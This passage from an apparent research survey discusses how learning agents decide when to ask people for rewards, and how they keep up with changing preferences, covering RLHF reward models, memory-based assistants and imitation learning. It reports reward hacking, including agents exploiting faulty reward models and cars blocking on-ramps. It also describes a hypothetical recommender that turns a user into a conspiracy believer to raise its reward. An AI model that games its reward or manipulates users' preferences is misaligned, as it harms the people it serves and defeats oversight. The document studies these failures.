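Suppose a simple domain with $d = 1$ fills 9,000 rounds and a complex one with $d = 9$ fills the other 1,000. QuFUR makes about half its queries in the complex domain, whereas a constant query rate would make only a tenth there. With the same total number of queries, QuFUR's regret is about a third as large. If each domain's complexity were proportional to its length, the two methods would do about equally well, so QuFUR's advantage depends on this unevenness. For the related problem of choosing among expert advisers,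 Chen and colleagues note that a fixed query rate is the best possible in the worst case.

They also extend the bounds to non-linear predictors by replacing $d_u$ with the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of inputs a learner may have to see before it can predict the outputs for the rest. Kong and Yang later used the same measure in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022) for an agent whose actions determine which states it meets.

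### When the agent causes the shift

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which takes it to new states even if the environment stays the same. Kong and Yang avoid this problem by separating exploration from queries. Their agent first explores the environment without any rewards. It then selects the state-action pairs it would learn most from asking about and sends them to a person in one batch. The person judges each as good or bad, and may be wrong. The number of queries depends on how complex the reward rule is, not on how complex the environment is or how close to optimal the agent has to be.

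One batch is enough here because the rewards are fixed and the exploration phase covers everything the agent may later want to do. Labels from an agent's early, clumsy behaviour lack that coverage. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of this missing coverage in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their agents learned simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without seeing the true reward. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and a neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The agent trained on the model's predictions while people continued to compare new clips.

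In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. To keep the tests consistent, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. The agents performed poorly. In some runs of the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the ball going in endless, identical rallies.

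Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The labels were correct and the rules of Pong hadn't changed, but a beginner loses nearly every point, so early clips probably contained many misses and few winning shots. By the time the agent could return every ball, it needed information about the value of scoring, and people had stopped answering its questions.

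The timing of labels may matter even when people keep providing them. In the Atari games, human labels often did only as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people labeled at an uneven rate, which can concentrate the labels in a narrow range of states. A designer who depends on human assessors should therefore spread their labeling hours over all of training.

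### Frozen reward models

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. If the developers collect no further comparisons, this procedure works like an agent that has stopped asking for rewards. The language model gradually produces responses unlike those that people judged, and people may like these responses less even as their scores keep rising.

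More labels of the original kind don't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the procedure can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels. A reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, so training makes it as accurate as possible on the responses in its data. The model that is most accurate on early responses is generally not the most accurate on later ones. This shift in responses is harmful only because the reward model is imperfect, as all reward models are in practice.

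One method retrains the reward model during training without new queries, by reusing the old labels and giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a small language model, its summaries beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the standard method. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries.

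The evidence for the reweighting itself is weaker than it looks from these figures, because Ackermann and colleagues also let the policy move further from its starting point after each stage. In a separate test with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining gap of about four points isn't much larger than the variation between runs in the main experiment. Ackermann and colleagues also flatten the weights heavily, so a pair of responses that has become a million times more likely gains at most about 1.4% in weight.

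Other methods also adapt the reward model without asking people. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the reward model to the policy's current responses, which trained the policy faster than a frozen reward model did. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the policy's own responses to improve the reward model and the policy together at every step. Such methods can make better use of old judgements, but if people dislike a new kind of response for a reason that never came up in the old comparisons, only a new query can reveal that reason.

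### Fresh labels during training

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models in four rounds to study the effect of new queries. In each round, a simulated labeller compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model. With the first round's reward model, the policy's true score collapsed to below zero once the policy had drifted far enough. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distance.

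The improvement came partly from labelling the policy's current behaviour, not only from having more labels. In one variant, each reward model learned from only the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, and this also prevented the collapse. Keeping the labels from all four rounds worked best, since old labels are still correct when only the agent's behaviour has changed. DAL and DARLING instead discard old data after an alarm, because a change in rewards makes those data misleading.

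The gains became small after three rounds, so here too the first queries helped most. A policy that had already learned to exploit a faulty reward model was also hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy in each round, it failed to recover after going wrong a second time, even with new labels. Starting each round from the original model was more reliable. An agent that asks again late may therefore need to undo some of what it has learned, which is a further disadvantage of waiting.

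Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for collecting labels with a nine-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). One schedule took all the labels from the starting policy. Another switched to the latest policy after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64. Their best method, which also updated after every 64 labels, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the first schedule's results with 200,000.

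Fresh labels account for only part of that tenfold saving, because the best method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which responses to compare. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods with continual updates improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. As in the other two studies, a reward model supplied the judgements, so the labeller's standards never changed.

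New queries can also repair a hand-written reward rule. For example, a rule that rewards cars for a high average speed may lead them to block motorway on-ramps, which keeps other traffic out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train an agent on such a rule, then ask a person to compare its behaviour with a safe reference policy's. They use the answers to correct the rule, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeat the process with the retrained agent. The queries cover behaviour that the agent has just adopted, where an error in the rule does the most damage. On a set of benchmark problems, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning the rewards from scratch.

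### How novelty triggers fail

The most serious weakness of a novelty trigger, which QuFUR shares, is that it doesn't react when the reward changes in a familiar state. If the program has already asked about a customer with two years of experience, another such customer is at distance 0 and won't trigger a question, however small the threshold. A designer who expects such changes also needs probes in familiar states.

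A trigger can also misclassify a new state as familiar. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires perfect distances between states. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which is still a major open problem. Real agents often rely on a neural network's representation of states, which may place two very different states close together. When errors are irreversible, even a good detector may be inadequate. If it misses 1% of dangerous new states and the agent meets 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that the detector misses at least one.

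Agents often use disagreement between networks, instead of distance, to decide when to ask. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Networks trained on similar data can all be confidently wrong about the same new state, leaving no disagreement to detect. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) describes a related problem in language models. Uncertainty estimates are unreliable when labels are few, so a policy may shift away from unexplored kinds of response too early, which gives people fewer chances to judge them.

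Other triggers waste queries on novelty that doesn't matter. One agent that Christiano and colleagues trained to drive alongside other cars in a racing game became confused when the background changed, though the task hadn't. A distance rule that counts the background would also query after every such change. In the customer example, suppose the program records a second feature that also ranges from 0 to 10 but has no effect on which reply is better. With a threshold of 1, there was room for ten queried customers before and there is room for at least 100 now, so the program could ask ten times as often without learning anything more. Removing the feature solves this, but the designer has to know it is irrelevant.

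A clock is an extreme case, because its reading never repeats. If the program treats the round number as a feature and counts 300 rounds as a distance of 1, every kind of customer it has asked about becomes unfamiliar again after 300 rounds. The program then asks again the next time that kind of customer appears, which is wasteful if rewards are fixed but lets it check for changes if they aren't. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the run, as it must when changes keep coming at a constant rate.

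## Keeping up with people whose preferences change

A personal assistant gets much the same requests every week, so a trigger that reacts to unfamiliar states rarely fires, even if the user's preferences have changed. Experiments with language-model assistants and robot arms show how agents fall behind and what helps them catch up. A harder question is whether an agent should follow every change it finds.

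### An assistant that stopped asking

Liang and colleagues proved that when an assistant receives no corrections, its mistakes can grow in proportion to the length of the run. They also tested assistants on simulated users, played by a second language model that was given a detailed profile of each user's preferences. The assistants ran on the language model GPT-4o and kept short written notes about each user. In household tasks they fetched objects or put them away, and in shopping tasks they chose one of three products or bought nothing.

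The experiment compares four agents. One has no memory. The ask-first agent may ask the user one clarifying question before it acts, but is never told whether it acted correctly. The corrected agent never asks, but the user corrects it after each mistake. The last agent both asks questions and receives corrections. A clarifying question differs slightly from the queries discussed so far, because the answer names the right action instead of scoring the last one, so a single answer about a favourite drink is enough to replace an outdated note.

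In phase 1, the agents learn each user's preferences from scratch. In phase 2, they handle new requests from memory, with no questions or corrections. Every user's preferences then change. In phase 3, the agents face the phase 1 requests again and can learn from the user as before, and phase 4 tests what they remember. Each phase has 30 tasks for each of 40 users in the household setting and 45 tasks for each of 20 users in the shop. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right in phases 2 and 4.

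| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Ask-first | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrected | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's text quotes 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its table lists them as results from before it.)

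In the household tasks, the ask-first agent went from 22 points above the agent without memory to 9 points below it. One user, Avery, shows how this happened. In phase 1 the agent asks for Avery's favourite drink and notes down herbal tea. By phase 3 Avery prefers coffee, but the agent finds its note, treats the request as clear and brings tea again. The corrected agent makes the same mistake once, then rewrites its note when Avery replies that coffee is now the favourite.

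The ask-first agent could ask in phase 3 but rarely did, because it asks only when it lacks a relevant note, and it already had notes from phase 1. Tucker and colleagues' argument about permanent stops applies here because the same request and the same note lead to the same decision every time. Replacing GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-4.1 didn't help the ask-first agent, whose household score after the change stayed at about 35%, while the corrected agent's score rose from 68.3% to 77.1%.

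The agent without memory can't learn, but it also improved in the household tasks, so the new preferences must have been easier to guess. The original users were deliberately given unusual tastes, such as wanting herbal tea when drowsy, and the change reversed them.

The shopping results are harder to interpret. All three agents with a memory did much better after the change than before it, and Liang and colleagues don't explain why. The ask-first agent may have kept asking questions in the shopping tasks. Each product has three features that matter, and the agent could ask only one question per task, so its notes probably still had gaps. It still finished 11 points behind the corrected agent, up from 4.5 before the change.

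Corrections have a large advantage here because the agent doesn't have to ask for them. Suppose a user's favourite drink changes once per 100 requests on average, and the agent loses 1 unit of reward for a wrong drink and 0.1 for a question. An agent that asks at every fifth request loses 0.02 per request on questions and another 0.02 on wrong drinks, since it brings an average of two after each change. If the user corrects every mistake, an agent that never asks brings only one wrong drink per change and loses 0.01 per request. If the user corrects only one mistake in four, that agent brings four wrong drinks per change on average and loses 0.04, the same as the agent that asks. If the user corrects even fewer mistakes, asking regularly is better.

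### How far to trust simulated users

In one run, Avery began a correction by saying that the old preference had completely flipped. Few people announce a change so plainly, and many don't bother to correct an assistant at all. In the shop, a program identifies the exact feature that made the agent's choice wrong. These users give the corrected agent better information than it could expect from real people.

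The changes are also unusually large. Liang and colleagues reversed every household preference at once and reshuffled the shopping preferences at random, so a stale note about a household preference was nearly always wrong. Real interests seem to change less. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of about a million user actions and classed 77% as reinforced (the user kept coming back to them), 8% as emerging and 13% as fading. Engagement is an imperfect sign of preference, since someone may stop looking at cameras because they have bought one. Still, if only a fifth of the household preferences had changed, the ask-first agent would probably have lost closer to 4 points than 18.

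Simulated users never tire of questions either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the wish to be asked as a preference in its own right. Its four simulated users, based on anonymised television characters, may want an assistant to act alone at work but to check with them before it writes to their family. These wishes can change too. After an assistant sends a message too early, a user may insist on approving every later one. How much users mind being asked therefore depends on the person and the situation, and the agent has to learn it like any other preference.

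Current memory systems kept up poorly with changing preferences over 99 sessions with each user. Systems that search past conversations for relevant passages chose no better than an assistant with no memory. A system that keeps notes in files did better, but it applied preferences outside the setting they came from.

### A robot whose teacher changes course

In imitation learning, a robot copies an expert's actions and can ask for the expert's action when it is unsure. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, designed a method for experts who change their approach, called ConformalDAgger. The robot puts an interval around each action it predicts, wide enough to contain the expert's action most of the time. It asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. After each round, it adjusts the distance $q_t$ from its prediction to the edge of the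 interval:

$$q_{t+1} - q_t = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,\gamma_t/p_t & \text{if the expert acts outside the interval (a miss)}\\ -\alpha\,\gamma_t/p_t & \text{if the expert acts inside it (a hit)}\\ 0 & \text{if the robot gets no feedback} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma_t$ sets the size of the adjustment. The designer chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable share of misses. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one action in ten falls outside. Dividing by $p_t$, the chance of seeing the expert's action, makes up for missing feedback. If the robot sees one action in five, each action it sees counts five times as much.

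Unlike QuFUR's uncertainty, the interval widens when answers contradict the robot's predictions, even in familiar situations. But it doesn't change without feedback.

In the simulated test, a robot arm carries a cup to the place the expert prefers, and the expert switches to a different place at episode 5 of 15. Before the switch, the expert intervened about 20% of the time. In the episode of the switch, the rate rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but was close to 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which relies on a classifier that flags unsafe actions and on disagreement between several networks. ConformalDAgger's robot then learned the new goal faster. It also retrained on only its latest 300 examples, so demonstrations of the old goal soon dropped out.

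Much of this feedback was unrequested, because Zhao and colleagues had the simulated expert step in at random with probability 0.2 in every round, whether or not the robot asked. If these interventions were independent of the robot's requests, a total feedback rate of 60% means that the robot asked in about half of all rounds, and a rate of 30% means about one round in eight. Before the switch it hardly asked. The random interventions could therefore supply evidence of the new goal to a robot that had almost stopped asking.

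The physical test depended even more on independent interventions. A robot arm learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard in a straight path, and the person teaching it by remote control then switched to a zigzag. The interface kept the rate of independent interventions at 20% by asking the person for input at random, so the system as a whole was probing at a fixed rate, on top of the robot's own requests.

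While the person kept to the straight path, the interval never became wide enough for the robot to ask. Since only feedback can widen the interval, a robot without the random requests would have kept wiping in a straight line and never asked about the zigzag. With the random requests, the robot asked for up to about 35 time steps of help, and after retraining it made a clearer zigzag than a robot trained with EnsembleDAgger. In the simulation, the chance of asking rose smoothly with the width of the interval and never reached zero, so the robot might eventually have discovered the change on its own.

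If a penalty for each query is deducted from the agent's reward, random feedback at this rate can lose more than it saves. In the running example with actions A and B, querying in 20% of 10,000 rounds would reduce its total reward by about 2,000, more than the 1,600 the agent loses by staying with A after A's reward falls. If the expert stepped in on only 1% of rounds, an attempt lasting 100 rounds would have a 37% chance of containing no intervention.

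People are also more likely to step in when the robot is about to make a mistake. This makes misses, where the expert's action falls outside the interval, look more common than they are. Suppose misses happen 10% of the time, and the expert steps in on 40% of them but only 10% of other occasions. About 31% of the actions the robot sees are then misses. Unless $p_t$ allows for this, the interval becomes too wide and the robot asks more often than it needs to. That wastes the expert's time but makes the robot less likely to overlook a change.

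The results were less striking in the other simulated tests. When the expert never changed, ConformalDAgger and most of the other methods asked for little help. When the goal moved in three stages, ConformalDAgger asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger in the middle stage and about as much in the other two. Its guarantee on how often the interval misses the expert's action holds for any sequence of expert actions, but only over long runs. At the sudden switch, the interval missed up to 40% of the expert's actions, and later about 20%.

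### Recognising a change and acting on it

An agent can have evidence that a preference has changed and still act on the old one. *TRACE* (2026) describes a user who first prefers familiar places and predictable outings, and later talks about exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. The system stored and retrieved both facts but never marked the first as outdated. When the user asked about tickets for a six-hour tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, the system's advice still drew on the old preference.

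In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between possible replies in 500 dialogues. When a user's preference was settled, people chose replies that acted on it 90% of the time. When the preference had become uncertain, they chose such replies less than 9% of the time, and most people favoured a reply that asked, checked or offered options. After the user had revised the preference, 26% of choices were for replies that switched straight to the new one, while 45% were for replies that asked for more information or checked first. An assistant can therefore have reason to ask even when it has recognised that a preference has changed.

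In their replies, eight language models acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of cases where it was uncertain and 52% of cases where the user had revised it. Given four candidate replies, the models picked a suitable one more than 80% of the time, but when writing freely they produced one in only 37% of uncertain cases and 48% of revised ones. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% and 68%.

Instructions, worked examples and a full history of the user's preferences didn't reliably help. Several of these prompts made the models more cautious overall, even when the preference was settled. Training worked better. In four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of strategy to people's choices raised it to 65.5%. Dey and colleagues therefore attribute the problem mainly to how models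 choose a response, which better memory alone would not fix.

Deleting an outdated preference can cause trouble too. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that keeps withdrawn preferences and marks them as withdrawn. In one test, several answers relied on a reworded version of a withdrawn preference. The agent could reject them because its memory still contained the preference, along with a warning not to use it. An agent that had deleted the preference would have had nothing to compare them with.

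Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, separate a user's preferences by how long they usually last. Their system distinguishes stable values, preferences tied to a setting or project, and passing goals. When a new statement contradicts its notes, it can revise a note, restrict it to one setting, hold the statement back until more evidence arrives, or ask. They prove that asking is better than any rule that doesn't ask if

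$$\kappa + \varepsilon < e_0$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of the question, $\varepsilon$ the chance that the answer is wrong, and $e_0$ the lowest chance of misjudging the statement without asking. If $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, a question is worthwhile when that chance is above 10%.

The system asks the user a question when it is very unsure which response is right, and its threshold allows about one question per twelve interactions. When a preference differed between settings, the system correctly limited the change to one setting in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a method that overwrites old notes. It also did somewhat better than that method on histories collected from 40 real people over two to three weeks, although every answer to its questions in this test was correct. Because it decides whether to ask only when new information arrives, it can still miss a change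 the user never mentions.

### Which preferences count

Most of these methods aim to align an agent with what a person wants now. Dynamic regret uses the same standard, since it scores each action by that round's rewards. Some benchmarks do too. For example, the scoring instructions for one test in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) define the newer preference as correct and the older one as outdated.

That is sensible for a favourite drink, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. An agent that follows her latest preference places the order, while one that learned her wishes at the start and never asked again refuses.

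To compare such policies, they let the reward function itself depend on $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Over $H$ rounds, with $s_t$ for the state and $a_t$ for the action, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

but the designer still has to choose which $\theta$ judges each round. It could be the current state of mind $\theta_t$, the initial one $\theta_0$, the final one $\theta_H$ or something else. Carroll and colleagues examine eight standards and find a serious objection to each.

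| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are in each round | Rewards the agent for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the agent influenced them |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Locks in old preferences and can leave the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the agent | Rules out improving on that course, and can still lead to harmful influence |
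| Constrained real-time | The person in each round, if the agent leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, with no weight on later rounds | Still allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and acting on it can still move the person away from it |
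| Unambiguous benefit | Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A query rule implies one of these standards, whether or not the designer intended it. An agent that asks only at the start follows initial preferences, while one that keeps asking moves towards the real-time standard. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback to the final standard, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

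### Preferences the agent has shaped

Carroll and colleagues illustrate influence with a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and at first rates them −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a believer and rates each further one +100. From the third round, the gains outweigh the initial loss, so an agent that maximises Bob's total real-time reward turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

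Dynamic regret would hardly reflect this. The agent has regret in the first round, when it shows Bob something he dislikes. After that, conspiracy theories are the best choice by Bob's current preferences, so its regret is zero. An agent that leaves Bob alone has zero regret throughout. Over a long run, the average regret of both agents approaches zero, even though the original Bob would have strongly preferred the agent that left him alone.

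Asking Bob again doesn't help, because he truthfully answers that he wants more. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a reward model at regular intervals, since a person whose preferences the system has locked in may confirm them. Asking more often shows that Bob has changed, but his answers alone don't show whether the agent caused the change.

An agent also gains more from influencing someone's preferences in longer runs, just as it gains more from querying. If changing the preferences loses 100 units of reward once and adds 1 in every later round, the change raises total reward when more than 100 rounds remain. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, an agent that maximises real-time reward will cause the change whenever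 the run is long enough.

Making the agent short-sighted removes only some of these incentives. For instance, a misleading headline attracts a click at once but reduces the reader's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will use such headlines, while one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid them.

One possible remedy is to judge the agent by the preferences people would have had without it. A company could estimate these by comparing its users with similar people who don't have the assistant, but this would give only an average. This standard would also rule out some welcome influence, since people use tutors and therapy programs partly because they want to change.

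Another of Carroll and colleagues' cases shows that even a perfect estimate can lead to a bad result. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it, and he would hate being one. Without the agent he would keep his ambition, so his natural preferences favour encouraging him. The agent then turns him into a poet who is unhappy in every round. The initial standard gives the same result.

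### Passing moods

A mood can look like a change of preference to an agent that can't detect the mood. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, Kate's favourite drink is Coke, but she prefers tea when she is sleepy. If the agent knows when she is sleepy, it can record tea as an exception. If it doesn't, it may respond to a correction on a sleepy morning by replacing Coke with tea, and then need another correction once she is no longer sleepy.

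Spacing out its questions helps an agent tell a passing mood from a lasting change. Suppose a mood affects Kate's answer on one day in ten and lasts all day. A single question has a 10% chance of falling on such a day, and so do three questions asked together. If the days are independent, three questions on separate days have only a 0.1% chance of all doing so. An agent that waits for three matching answers on different days is much less likely to mistake a mood for a lasting change, but it recognises a real change two days later than if it had acted on the first one.

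Hossain and colleagues build in a similar delay by requiring repeated, strong evidence before their system overwrites a stable value. They also let confidence in old notes fade at different speeds. At their basic settings, without new evidence, confidence halves in about 70 days for a stable value, about a week for a preference tied to a context, and less than a day and a half for a passing goal.

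Alice's case remains difficult even with well-spaced questions. If she asks for fast food on three separate days, the agent has good evidence that the wish is lasting, but it still doesn't know whether it should follow her earlier instruction. She could settle this in advance by stating how to cancel the instruction, for example only after a day's wait. The agent would then follow her own rule about which of her preferences counts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such a rule directly.

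Sometimes a person has no stable preference. *Vision* (2026) points out that a person may consider two options equally good, or decide on grounds the assistant can't observe. Repeated questions may then annoy the user without making the assistant's predictions more reliable. The paper suggests letting users set a limit on questions or mark situations in which the assistant shouldn't interrupt.

### A change of raters

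When a new assessor takes over, the agent's rewards can change even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose three assessors work equal shifts for the software company. Two prefer short answers and one prefers step-by-step instructions, each by 0.2 points. An agent that adapts to whoever is on duty can achieve almost zero dynamic regret, but customers with the same question get different answers depending on the shift. An agent that follows the average always gives short answers and loses 0.2 points per round in a third of shifts.

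If the assessors stand in for the customers, following the rota makes little sense, because their disagreement is measurement error. The average is a better guide, unless one assessor understands the customers better than the others. If the three people are the agent's own users, their disagreement reflects real differences in what they want, so the agent should learn each person's preferences. When they share a decision and want incompatible things, asking them more questions can clarify the disagreement but can't resolve it. *Vision* recommends storing each person's preferences separately from the procedure for reconciling them, so that the agent can ask a person directly when it lacks their view.

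A model can learn to predict an unfamiliar person's choices from a handful of earlier ones, as Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) show in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. A choice between two options doesn't show how strong the preference is, and they prove that a simplified version of their model can stay biased however many choices it sees. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so the researchers added response times. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, the model predicted unfamiliar raters' choices with 70.5% accuracy when given 16 examples with response times, compared with 63.1% without response times.

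The proof applies to one kind of model. Under the same assumptions, a standard logistic regression fitted to the new rater's choices alone would become accurate with enough data. But response times can make each paid comparison more informative, which helps an agent that can afford only a few.

Neither method can determine whether a new assessor has the authority to change what the agent does. The operator usually knows when the assessors change and why. If the company has adopted a new policy, the agent should query again to learn it. If the new assessor has misunderstood the old policy, the operator should correct the assessor before the agent requests more judgements.
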